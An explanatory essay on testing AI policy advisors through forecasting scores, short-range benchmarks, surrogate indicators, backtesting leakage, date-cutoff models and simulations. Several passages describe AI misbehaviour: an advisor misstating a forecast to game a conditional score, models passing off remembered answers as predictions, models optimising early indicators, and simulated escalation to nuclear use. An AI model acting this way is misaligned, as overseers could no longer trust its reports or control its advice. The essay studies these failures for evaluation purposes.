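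In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the price was badly biased but thought the bias could be avoided. It arises when people set prices, new information then appears, and the decision depends on that information. Hanson would hold the market just before the decision and let insiders trade in it. If the date is uncertain, each possible date would have its own market, with waiting as one of the options. *Decision Selection Bias*, from Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, adds a remedy in which the government commits to rolling two dice and, if both show one, flipping a coin to decide the policy. Prices that apply only if both dice show one are free of the bias.

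*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that prices can mislead even when the market itself makes the decision. Its example is a proposal to build a useless half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe the market would approve such a waste only when the economy was strong, they will treat approval as a sign of a strong economy. That makes bets conditional on approval more valuable, so the bull gets built. This could happen, but it depends on traders sharing that belief, and the essay's evidence from real markets is circumstantial.

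Hanson's remedy, applied to an AI advisor, would mean telling it everything the decision-makers know and asking it just before they decide. Officials can also ask it what would happen if a coin flip made them sign the treaty. That is the right question, but they could score the answer only if they actually let a coin flip decide.

Scoring conditional forecasts can even reward lying. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) reviews proofs of this, beginning with one by Othman and Sandholm in 2010. Suppose an advisor knows plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has 10%. The government adopts whichever plan gets the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, by its squared error. An honest advisor gets plan A adopted and has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the advisor instead claims that plan A has a 5% chance and reports plan B truthfully, the government adopts plan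 B, the expected error falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the false forecast is never checked. Chen and colleagues proved in 2014 that honest forecasts can again earn the best expected score if the government gives every option some chance of adoption and adjusts the scores for those chances.

### Where experience can teach strategic skill

Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" if the cases people learn from match the ones they will face, apart from random error. In a "wicked" environment, the two differ systematically, for instance because some results are missing or the learner's own actions have distorted them. Strategy is a wicked environment because no one sees how rejected advice would have turned out, and because acting on a forecast can bring about the outcome it predicted. More cases with the same problems may not help.

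Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters, expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The work of experienced firefighters and nurses often meets both. Long-term political forecasting meets neither, in their view, because history is too complex to predict. They rely on Tetlock's finding that experts forecast such events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

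Most strategic fields fall between firefighting and long-term political forecasting. Kahneman and Klein count warfare as an environment with valid cues, despite its uncertainty, and exercises can give commanders quick feedback on tactics. Predicting whether a war will leave a country safer in 20 years is much closer to political forecasting. Central bankers decide often and have plenty of data, but their feedback is slow and confounded. There are many cases of sanctions, but their results are unclear. A treaty on training AI systems has few close precedents and would probably fail both conditions.

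These conditions apply to human intuition, and those for an AI may be less demanding. Kahneman and Klein note that simple algorithms often beat people when cues are weak, because algorithms apply the cues consistently. An AI might find faint patterns across thousands of past policy decisions, more than any official could keep in mind. But Kahneman and Klein also say that an algorithm needs a measurable outcome, a set of similar cases and fairly stable conditions. The largest strategic choices often lack all three.

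### What experiments can and cannot reach

For some policies, researchers can estimate the counterfactual well. A randomised trial assigns the policy by chance, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. In the late 1990s Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school, starting in some randomly chosen villages about 18 months before others. Researchers could use the villages still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the payments.

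Governments often introduce a policy in stages without randomising the order. Researchers can still compare early and late adopters if they have good reason to think both would have followed similar paths without the policy. Natural experiments rely on a similar assumption. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in the two states and found no loss of jobs in New Jersey, a result that other economists disputed.

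These methods could apply to much policy advice, including advice on schools, policing and benefits. They could also have applied to the probation reform in England and Wales, which the ministry could have tried in a few areas first. A government could also randomise access to the advisor. For example, it could give an AI advisor to 100 of 200 similar councils, chosen by lot, and compare how the two groups fared without scoring any single recommendation. The result would still take years for slow policies, and it would apply to the kinds of decision councils make.

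Randomized experiments require many similar units that do not affect one another much. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) could measure the effect of random bets on prices because its experiment covered 817 markets. A country deciding on a treaty is a single case, and its rivals will react to whatever it does. If a dangerous technology spreads worldwide after its release, no unaffected group remains for comparison. Governments also will not choose at random whether to go to war.

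Experiments can test some of the claims behind such advice. If an AI advisor recommends the treaty because inspectors would catch most cheating, officials could hide mock violations at randomly chosen data centres and count how many the inspectors find. They would still have to rely on the advisor's prediction of whether rival governments will cheat.

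## Short-range forecasts and early indicators as evidence

Officials cannot run a trial on a rival government's intentions, so the most popular substitute for waiting is to test an advisor on questions that resolve sooner. An AI can make thousands of forecasts that can be checked within days or months, and build up a large record before anyone needs its advice on a treaty.

Philip Tetlock had a similar problem with human experts. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. He started scoring their predictions. From 2011 to 2015 he co-led the winning team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the volunteers who did best became known as superforecasters.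 They are now the usual human standard for AI forecasters, though they earned the name on questions that mostly resolved within a year.

### Scoring a probability

Most comparisons use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an AI gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting until the end of the month. The AI scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the ceasefire lasts and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it collapses. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

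Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score under the squared-error rule, where lower scores are better. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. In general, a forecast that misses the true probability by d adds d² to the expected score. This holds as long as every forecast gets scored, but a forecast about a policy option may go unscored if the government rejects that option.

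### Where AI forecasters stand

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters. Every two weeks, an automated system releases new questions about the future. This prevents leakage, where a model has already seen the answer in its training data or in a search. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest come from databases, and one example asks whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered a sample of 200 questions, and their median forecast beat every model.

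The models then narrowed the gap quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model in 2025, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. In early 2026 the gap was 0.017. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds equated this to about a year of progress and expected the gap to close that November.

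The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed sooner than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. It also outranked the superforecasters on market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

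Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs contests between its best human forecasters and AI bots. Its spring 2026 contest compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on 99 questions that all resolved within about five months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. In mid-2025 the bots scored −20, meaning they gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, a difference of about 1%. In the summer contest they scored −0.26, a gap that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) found far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock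 Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, in August.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human scores still come from that single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and did little updating. They normally discuss their forecasts in teams, which makes the forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

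The firm also objects that AI systems may lean on market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 423,396 forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price shown. None did reliably better after Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

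Relying on market prices is a problem for governments, because a cabinet choosing a secret negotiating position has no market price to show its advisor. But copying cannot fully explain the bots' accuracy. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and the bots still nearly matched the professionals. A founder of a forecasting company told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. An AI cannot make money by agreeing with the market price, but people whose AI lost money are less likely to report it.

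The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, and few ministers have a human advisor who could demonstrate that level of accuracy.

### From months to years

The treaty advice takes five years to resolve, and none of these results covers a forecast that long. ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead on its database questions, but the next horizon after one year is three years. Because the benchmark began in July 2024, none of the longer forecasts can resolve before July 2027.

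Human forecasters have a longer record, and it is discouraging. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy had fallen toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

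*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) tested long-range forecasters under more favorable conditions, scoring forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that seldom change. Forecasters estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would move within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

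That last finding partly supports using short-range tests. If an AI can beat a sensible baseline on next year's nuclear programmes, its ten-year forecasts about nuclear programmes deserve more attention. But the study covered few topics, and its result doesn't justify trusting the same AI's forecasts about borders. An overall score can hide differences between topics. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

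The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tried to connect short-range and very long-range forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how about 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts, debated 59 questions about long-run risks. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers hoped that early results would help show which forecasters to believe.

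Three years of short-range results did not narrow the eightfold disagreement about extinction. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear relation to how much long-run risk they expected.

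Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. They gave 2.3% and 8.6% chances, respectively, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did that July. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest, from 2021 to 2023, in which machine-learning researchers improved after a year but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. In mid-2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), and AI did solve one. Forecasters who are excellent on elections and interest rates may be poor guides to AI progress, which a government would rely on them to predict when deciding on a treaty about AI training.

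Some direct evidence shows that short-range rankings of AI forecasters can reverse at longer ranges. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave about 30 models data from the early weeks of pre-vaccine measles outbreaks in US states and asked each for a range of possible case numbers in later weeks. The more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse twenty weeks ahead, with the rank correlation between capability and accuracy falling from 0.64 to −0.41. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulated strategy game, and more capable models also did worse on long-range forecasts of COVID-19, hyperinflation and house prices before the 2000s crash.

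The more capable models were better at detecting accelerating growth, but then projected it too far. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, and its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform could end the inflation, but its central forecasts were still about seven million times too high. When the series grew in a straight line before crashing, the more capable models kept their advantage over the less capable ones.

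The usual scoring hides this kind of error. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts only on whether a value would pass some threshold, the more capable models no longer looked worse. The Brier score on a yes-or-no question can never exceed 1, no matter how far off the underlying number is. An official who picked an advisor from a Brier leaderboard could therefore pick the worst one for an arms race or an epidemic, where growth may accelerate and then break from its trend.

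Most of these tests gave the models numbers without labels, which no government would do. Naming the country and the start date removed the problem for COVID-19, but naming the setting did nothing for hyperinflation. Other research has found similar but milder effects. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a small model trained for the task beat the much larger GLM-5.3 at short horizons, by 56.4 points to 48.9, but lost at long ones, by 52.3 to 57.4. Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, proved a related result for models of systems that evolve step by step, like the weather. Models fitted to short horizons predict long ones worse, while models fitted to long horizons also do well at short ones but are harder to train. Developers who train advisors on questions that resolve quickly, because those are the ones with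 answers, may be improving short-range skill partly by sacrificing long-range skill.

### What a forecasting score leaves untested

Even a perfect long-range forecaster would not necessarily be a good advisor, because an advisor also has to think of options. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy's advisors talked mostly about air strikes. Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade, which someone had to think of before anyone could estimate its chances of success. Forecasting contests give entrants the questions, so they don't test whether an AI would have thought of such an option itself.

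Forecasting tournaments also supply questions with clear answers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that experts word these questions carefully so that judges can score them, and that real situations are messier. A good tournament question might be "Will the country join the treaty by June?", but the cabinet has to answer "Is this treaty worth what we would give up for it?" Much of an advisor's work is breaking that second question into parts that someone can investigate.

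A forecasting score also cannot show whose aims an advisor serves. Suppose the advisor correctly forecasts that a treaty will cost 2% of national income and lower the risk of a serious AI accident from 3% to 2%. A cautious government should sign the treaty and a poor one perhaps should not, but the forecast would score equally well for both.

Advice also depends on predicting what an action would change, whereas most contest questions are about what will happen. Skill at those may not carry over even to conditional questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

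An advisor with a good average score can also make an error that would ruin a strategic decision. Suppose the true chance that a policy leads to catastrophe is 5% and the advisor estimates 1%. The error adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, less than a tenth of the 2025 gap between the best model and superforecasters. Yet a government might accept a 1% risk and refuse a 5% one. It would take a great many resolved cases to detect the difference.

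A poor score on short-range forecasts is more informative than a good one, so officials can use these tests to reject advisors with more confidence than to choose one. An AI that cannot tell whether a ceasefire will last the month should not be advising on the war. Officials can make the test more relevant by picking questions close to the decision. For the treaty, these might be whether a rival will admit inspectors by March, or how many advanced chips it will import this year. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision-makers for a similar reason. An advisor that gets fifty of these questions right has shown that it understands something about the rival, though perhaps not what the rival will do once cheating becomes worthwhile.

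### Estimating slow effects from early indicators

Another way to shorten the wait is to score the slow policy itself on its early effects. Medical researchers and economists use the term "surrogate" for an early result that stands in for a later one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues showed in *The Surrogate Index* (2019) how to combine several surrogates to estimate the long-term effect of a programme such as job training.

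Researchers start with older data on people whose early and late results they both know. From these they work out the average late result for each pattern of early results. This prediction is the surrogate index:

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the long-term outcome, S the early indicators, X what researchers knew about each person beforehand, and E an average. They then take a new experiment in which only early results are in, calculate the index for everyone, and compare those who got the programme (W = 1) with those who did not (W = 0):

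estimated long-term effect = E[h(S, X) | W = 1] − E[h(S, X) | W = 0]

Suppose that in the older data, people who had a job after one year worked 70% of the time over the next decade, and those without one worked 20% of the time. A new training programme raises the share with a job after one year from 40% to 52%. The average index is 0.52 × 70% + 0.48 × 20% = 46% with the programme, and 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 20% = 40% without it. The researchers would estimate, nine years early, that the programme raises long-term employment by six percentage points.

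The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold:

- Chance, or something equivalent to it, decided who got the programme.
- The programme affects the long-term outcome only through the early indicators. Among people with the same early results and background, it makes no further difference who was in the programme.
- Early results predict late ones in the new experiment just as they did in the older data.

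Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. They could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years using employment from only the first year and a half. This estimate was also more precise than the one from the full data, with a 35% smaller standard error, because it left out later changes in employment unrelated to the programme.

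A similar method for strategic advice would save years of waiting, but job training has features that strategy mostly lacks. In California, thousands of people took part, training was assigned at random, and the labour market of the following decade was similar enough to that of the previous one for earlier patterns to hold.

A new technology can weaken the link between early and later employment. Suppose that three years after the training, AI takes over many of the jobs that participants found. People with a job after one year now work only 45% of the time over the decade, while the others still work 20%. The true effect of the programme is 0.12 × 25, or three points, but the index still gives six. Researchers could not detect the mistake from the first year's data. If the programme had trained people specifically for the jobs that disappeared, the effect could be even smaller.

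A policy can also by itself break the link between an early indicator and the outcome it is meant to predict. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The trial included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the early indicator was good in every case. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo, because the drugs killed patients in another way even though they improved the indicator.

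The 1987 missile treaty had excellent early indicators, but they did not predict the breach that eventually ended it. For a treaty on training AI systems, officials would have to guess which early signs matter, because no earlier treaty of that kind has run its course. They might count completed inspections or declared chips, but a rival that intended to cheat would make sure those numbers looked good.

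Athey and colleagues suggest checking an index against intermediate results as they arrive. If an index built on the first six months correctly predicts the effects at two years, officials can trust its year-five estimate somewhat more. Officials should also keep the indicators out of the advisor's training. An AI rewarded for good six-month numbers would learn to recommend policies that produce them. The link between those numbers and later success was found in policies that nobody had chosen for that purpose, so it may not hold for the AI's recommendations.

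## Testing advisors on past and simulated decisions

Officials can test an advisor on old decisions whose results are already known, instead of guessing at slow effects from early signs. Forecasters call this backtesting or past-casting. For example, officials could give an AI the papers that the American government had in 1987 and ask whether to sign the missile treaty with the Soviet Union. They could also ask how likely it is that both countries will destroy the missiles it covers by the 1991 deadline, and how likely it is that the treaty will still be in force in 2020. They could score both forecasts the same afternoon, and could easily repeat the test on hundreds of other decisions.

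Testing an AI advisor on a past decision works only if the AI has no information about the outcome. If the decision concerned a treaty that later collapsed, a current model's training data will include many accounts of the collapse. Information about the outcome can also leak through search results and even the choice of questions.

### Leakage from training data

The simplest remedy for hindsight is to tell the model to answer as if it were at a past date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using multiple-choice questions about American facts tied to specific dates, such as a month's inflation rate or a decision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the questions that a simple rule could not answer, guessing would get about 27% right. GPT-5 got 76% right, although it claimed to know only 38% of the answers. When the researchers told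 it to answer as of a past date, the share of answers it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, because it was still using remembered answers and only labelling them as predictions.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, looked for the same problem in economic forecasts. For each of 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025, they gave three open models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) the latest US figures for interest rates, growth and inflation and asked for forecasts one year ahead. They told the models not to use any other knowledge of the three years before the forecast, or of anything later. They then repeated the request with the same figures but said it was February 2030. For each set of figures, they collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one. A model that obeyed would produce the same spread of forecasts both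 times, because it would rely only on the figures. All three models failed the test on all three indicators.

The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. The models mostly described the start of a recession when the figures for November 2008 carried their real date, but put more emphasis on the risk of inflation when the same figures carried the 2030 date.

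A model can fail this test without using knowledge of the future. Anyone forecasting in November 2008 would have known that banks were in trouble, and the models may have drawn on that knowledge. Doing so would have broken the prompt's rules, but it would not have been hindsight. Models may also react to a date for no good reason, though Eliseev and Seleznev found that this could not explain the whole gap. Their second test allowed knowledge up to the forecast date and produced a clearer case of hindsight. Forecasting from August 2008, Qwen3 cited the sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

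Even without leakage, a test on the past may overstate a model's ability. The model's training data includes speeches, policy details and commentary from 2008 that go far beyond the figures in the prompt. It will have much less background on a crisis that begins after its training ends, which is the kind a government would need advice on.

Testers can avoid outcomes the model remembers by using only events from after its stated training cutoff. But this leaves at most a year or two of events for a current model, and stated cutoffs are unreliable. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge faded in mid-2021, more than two years before its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible error in the other direction. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when told that its cutoff was November, it gave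 the correct date of a summit held that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the summit. Using only events from after the model's release date is safer.

### How a little leakage distorts a score

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the truth:

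f = (1 − w)h + wo

Here h is the honest forecast, o is the outcome (1 or 0, as in the Brier score), and w is how far the leak pulls the forecast towards the truth. The leak multiplies the error by (1 − w), so it multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². The score therefore improves by

(h − o)² × w(2 − w).

Suppose a model would honestly have given the missile treaty a 30% chance of collapsing by 2020. The treaty did collapse, so the honest forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. If w is 0.5, the model instead forecasts 65%, halfway between its honest forecast and the actual outcome, and scores 0.12. This removes three-quarters of the penalty, yet a forecast of 65% does not look like a memorised answer.

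The first factor in the formula is large when the forecast without leakage was badly wrong, so leakage helps most with surprises. Zhang and Stadie confirmed this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed from one copy's set. For questions whose outcome appeared in 64 documents, leakage improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest. A single document improved the score by about 0.01 on average. An advisor's score would therefore be least reliable on decisions that surprised people at the time, which are the ones officials would most like to test it on.

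A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, since leakage should raise the earlier scores. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison between older and newer questions for five leading models, but used only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so leakage was impossible. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, because a model's training data legitimately helps more with questions about the months close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie proved that past scores alone, however many there are, cannot distinguish this advantage from leakage. Testers need outside evidence, such as scores from a second model whose training data could not have included the answers. Using such methods, they found a sudden drop in GPT-5.5's performance at its cutoff, which is a sign of leakage. They found no significant leakage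 in several other models, though they could have missed a small effect.

### Leakage from search results and questions

An advisor tested on past decisions also needs documents from the time, and search engines are poor at excluding later ones. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to search for pages published before each of 393 resolved forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly hinted at the answer, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. On 93 of the questions, a model that read only pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. When it read the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.11.

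Some of these leaks are hard to filter out. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another long-range missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database from 2017 that included launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article displayed beside a link to news of a December 2023 launch. A search on whether the United States and Iran would go to war returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

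The ranking of search results can also leak information about later events, even if every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a defence with four layers: a date filter, a second model that screens pages for leaks, date limits on data tools, and a block on the sites that publish the answers. A copy of the web saved on the right date would be safer still, if one were available.

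The questions can also give away their answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 the traveller could not yet know that it was no. If a test given in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth lived to 100, a model can infer that she did not, because she would have reached that age in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because news mostly covers things that happened. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

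A set of strategic decisions drawn from history books would be full of disasters and triumphs, because those are the ones people remember. An advisor could then do well on the test by predicting extreme outcomes. Officials can avoid this by using a rule to choose cases regardless of their results, such as including every treaty a government considered in a given decade.

### Models that stop at a fixed date

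Training a model only on data from before the decisions it is tested on would directly solve the memory problem. Finnveden proposed this in the Forethought essay, and would leave out the last three years of data, or possibly the last 30 or 300, and use the models to experiment with long-range forecasting. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also recommends models with strict historical cutoffs.

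As of late 2026, several such models exist, all of them small. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes chat models built on the same principle.

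Other models have much earlier training cutoffs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. It was the largest historical model they knew of in April 2026.

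Luo and colleagues compared several of these with modern models on an easy set of school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% |

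The historical models are at some disadvantage because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. But the historical models also do poorly on events from their own times. The chat version of talkie could explain and correctly date 34.5% of a set of major events from before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM could do so for 6.2%.

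Some later information still leaks into the training data. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series that began before 1913, whose later volumes the library had filed under the year of the first. They found such leaks for under 1% of the later events they asked about.

Researchers have so far given these models narrow forecasting tests, which are very different from advising on a treaty. DatedGPT's makers had it predict stock returns. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) tested a related kind of model that takes only numbers as input, with a new cutoff each year. When forecasting international markets a year ahead, the model had squared errors 11–13% smaller than those of a forecast based on the historical average. Levine and colleagues measured the probability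 talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the probabilities levelled off.

### Testing the method instead of the advisor

The early models are weak mainly because high-quality old text is scarce. People have to scan it from paper, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine-read scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

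Far more text is available for a cutoff of 2015 or 2020, but the obstacle is that a developer would have to pay for a large training run that produced an outdated model. Finnveden proposes a cheaper method, which is to train a model on all the text in date order and save copies along the way. Each copy could then forecast the years after its latest training text. But the developer has to commit to this before the run begins, and Finnveden thought it too risky for an expensive model until smaller trials had shown that date ordering did no harm.

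Even a perfect historical model would not be the advisor the government uses. Zhang and Stadie reject retraining as a check on leading models because a model old enough to be uncontaminated is too outdated to stand in for the current one. A paper by He and colleagues offers its models' results as a conservative lower bound on accuracy, which is fair if more capable models forecast better. That isn't a safe assumption, because more capable models did worse at long range in the measles and hyperinflation forecasts.

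Researchers may still learn from these tests which ways of questioning a model work. They could ask a 1930 model and a 1990 model for 20-year forecasts, with and without instructions to start from how often similar events have happened or to argue against their first answer. If the same instructions improved forecasts in both periods and for models of different sizes, officials would have some reason to use them with a current advisor. They would learn much less about whether the advisor's answers are good enough to act on.

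### History ran only once

Suppose the leakage problem is solved, and an advisor agrees with what the government did in 70 of 100 past decisions. Officials can look up how those 70 turned out. But they can't look up what would have happened if the government had followed the advisor in the other 30, where its advice would have changed something. For example, the success of Kennedy's blockade of Cuba in October 1962 doesn't show whether an advisor that recommended air strikes was reckless or right.

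If officials marked the advisor wrong whenever it disagreed with a decision that turned out well, they would reward it for imitating past leaders. Archives sometimes help officials judge the option that leaders rejected. Decades after the Cuban missile crisis, historians learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which suggests an American invasion would have been far more dangerous than Kennedy's advisors realised. For most decisions, though, officials can score only the advisor's forecasts of what followed from the choice leaders made.

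History also provides few independent cases. The 80 quarterly dates that Eliseev and Seleznev used include only one global financial crisis and one pandemic. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) warns that with so few economic data points, comparing forecasts has little power to detect whether a model is using knowledge of later events. Such comparisons would have as much trouble detecting a modest difference in skill between advisors.

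### Simulations and war games

A simulation can test the option that decision-makers rejected. Researchers assign AI agents the roles of governments, companies or voters, simulate a treaty a thousand times with a country as a member and a thousand times with it outside, and compare the results. Each run takes minutes and doesn't harm real people.

In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five language models each took a turn running a world of eight countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. This might be a warning about giving such models military power, but it is weak evidence of what eight real governments would do.

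Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses broadly matched the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their responses. Real crises depend heavily on who is in charge, so a simulation in which the leaders' characters hardly matter would be a poor test of an advisor's judgement about a particular rival.

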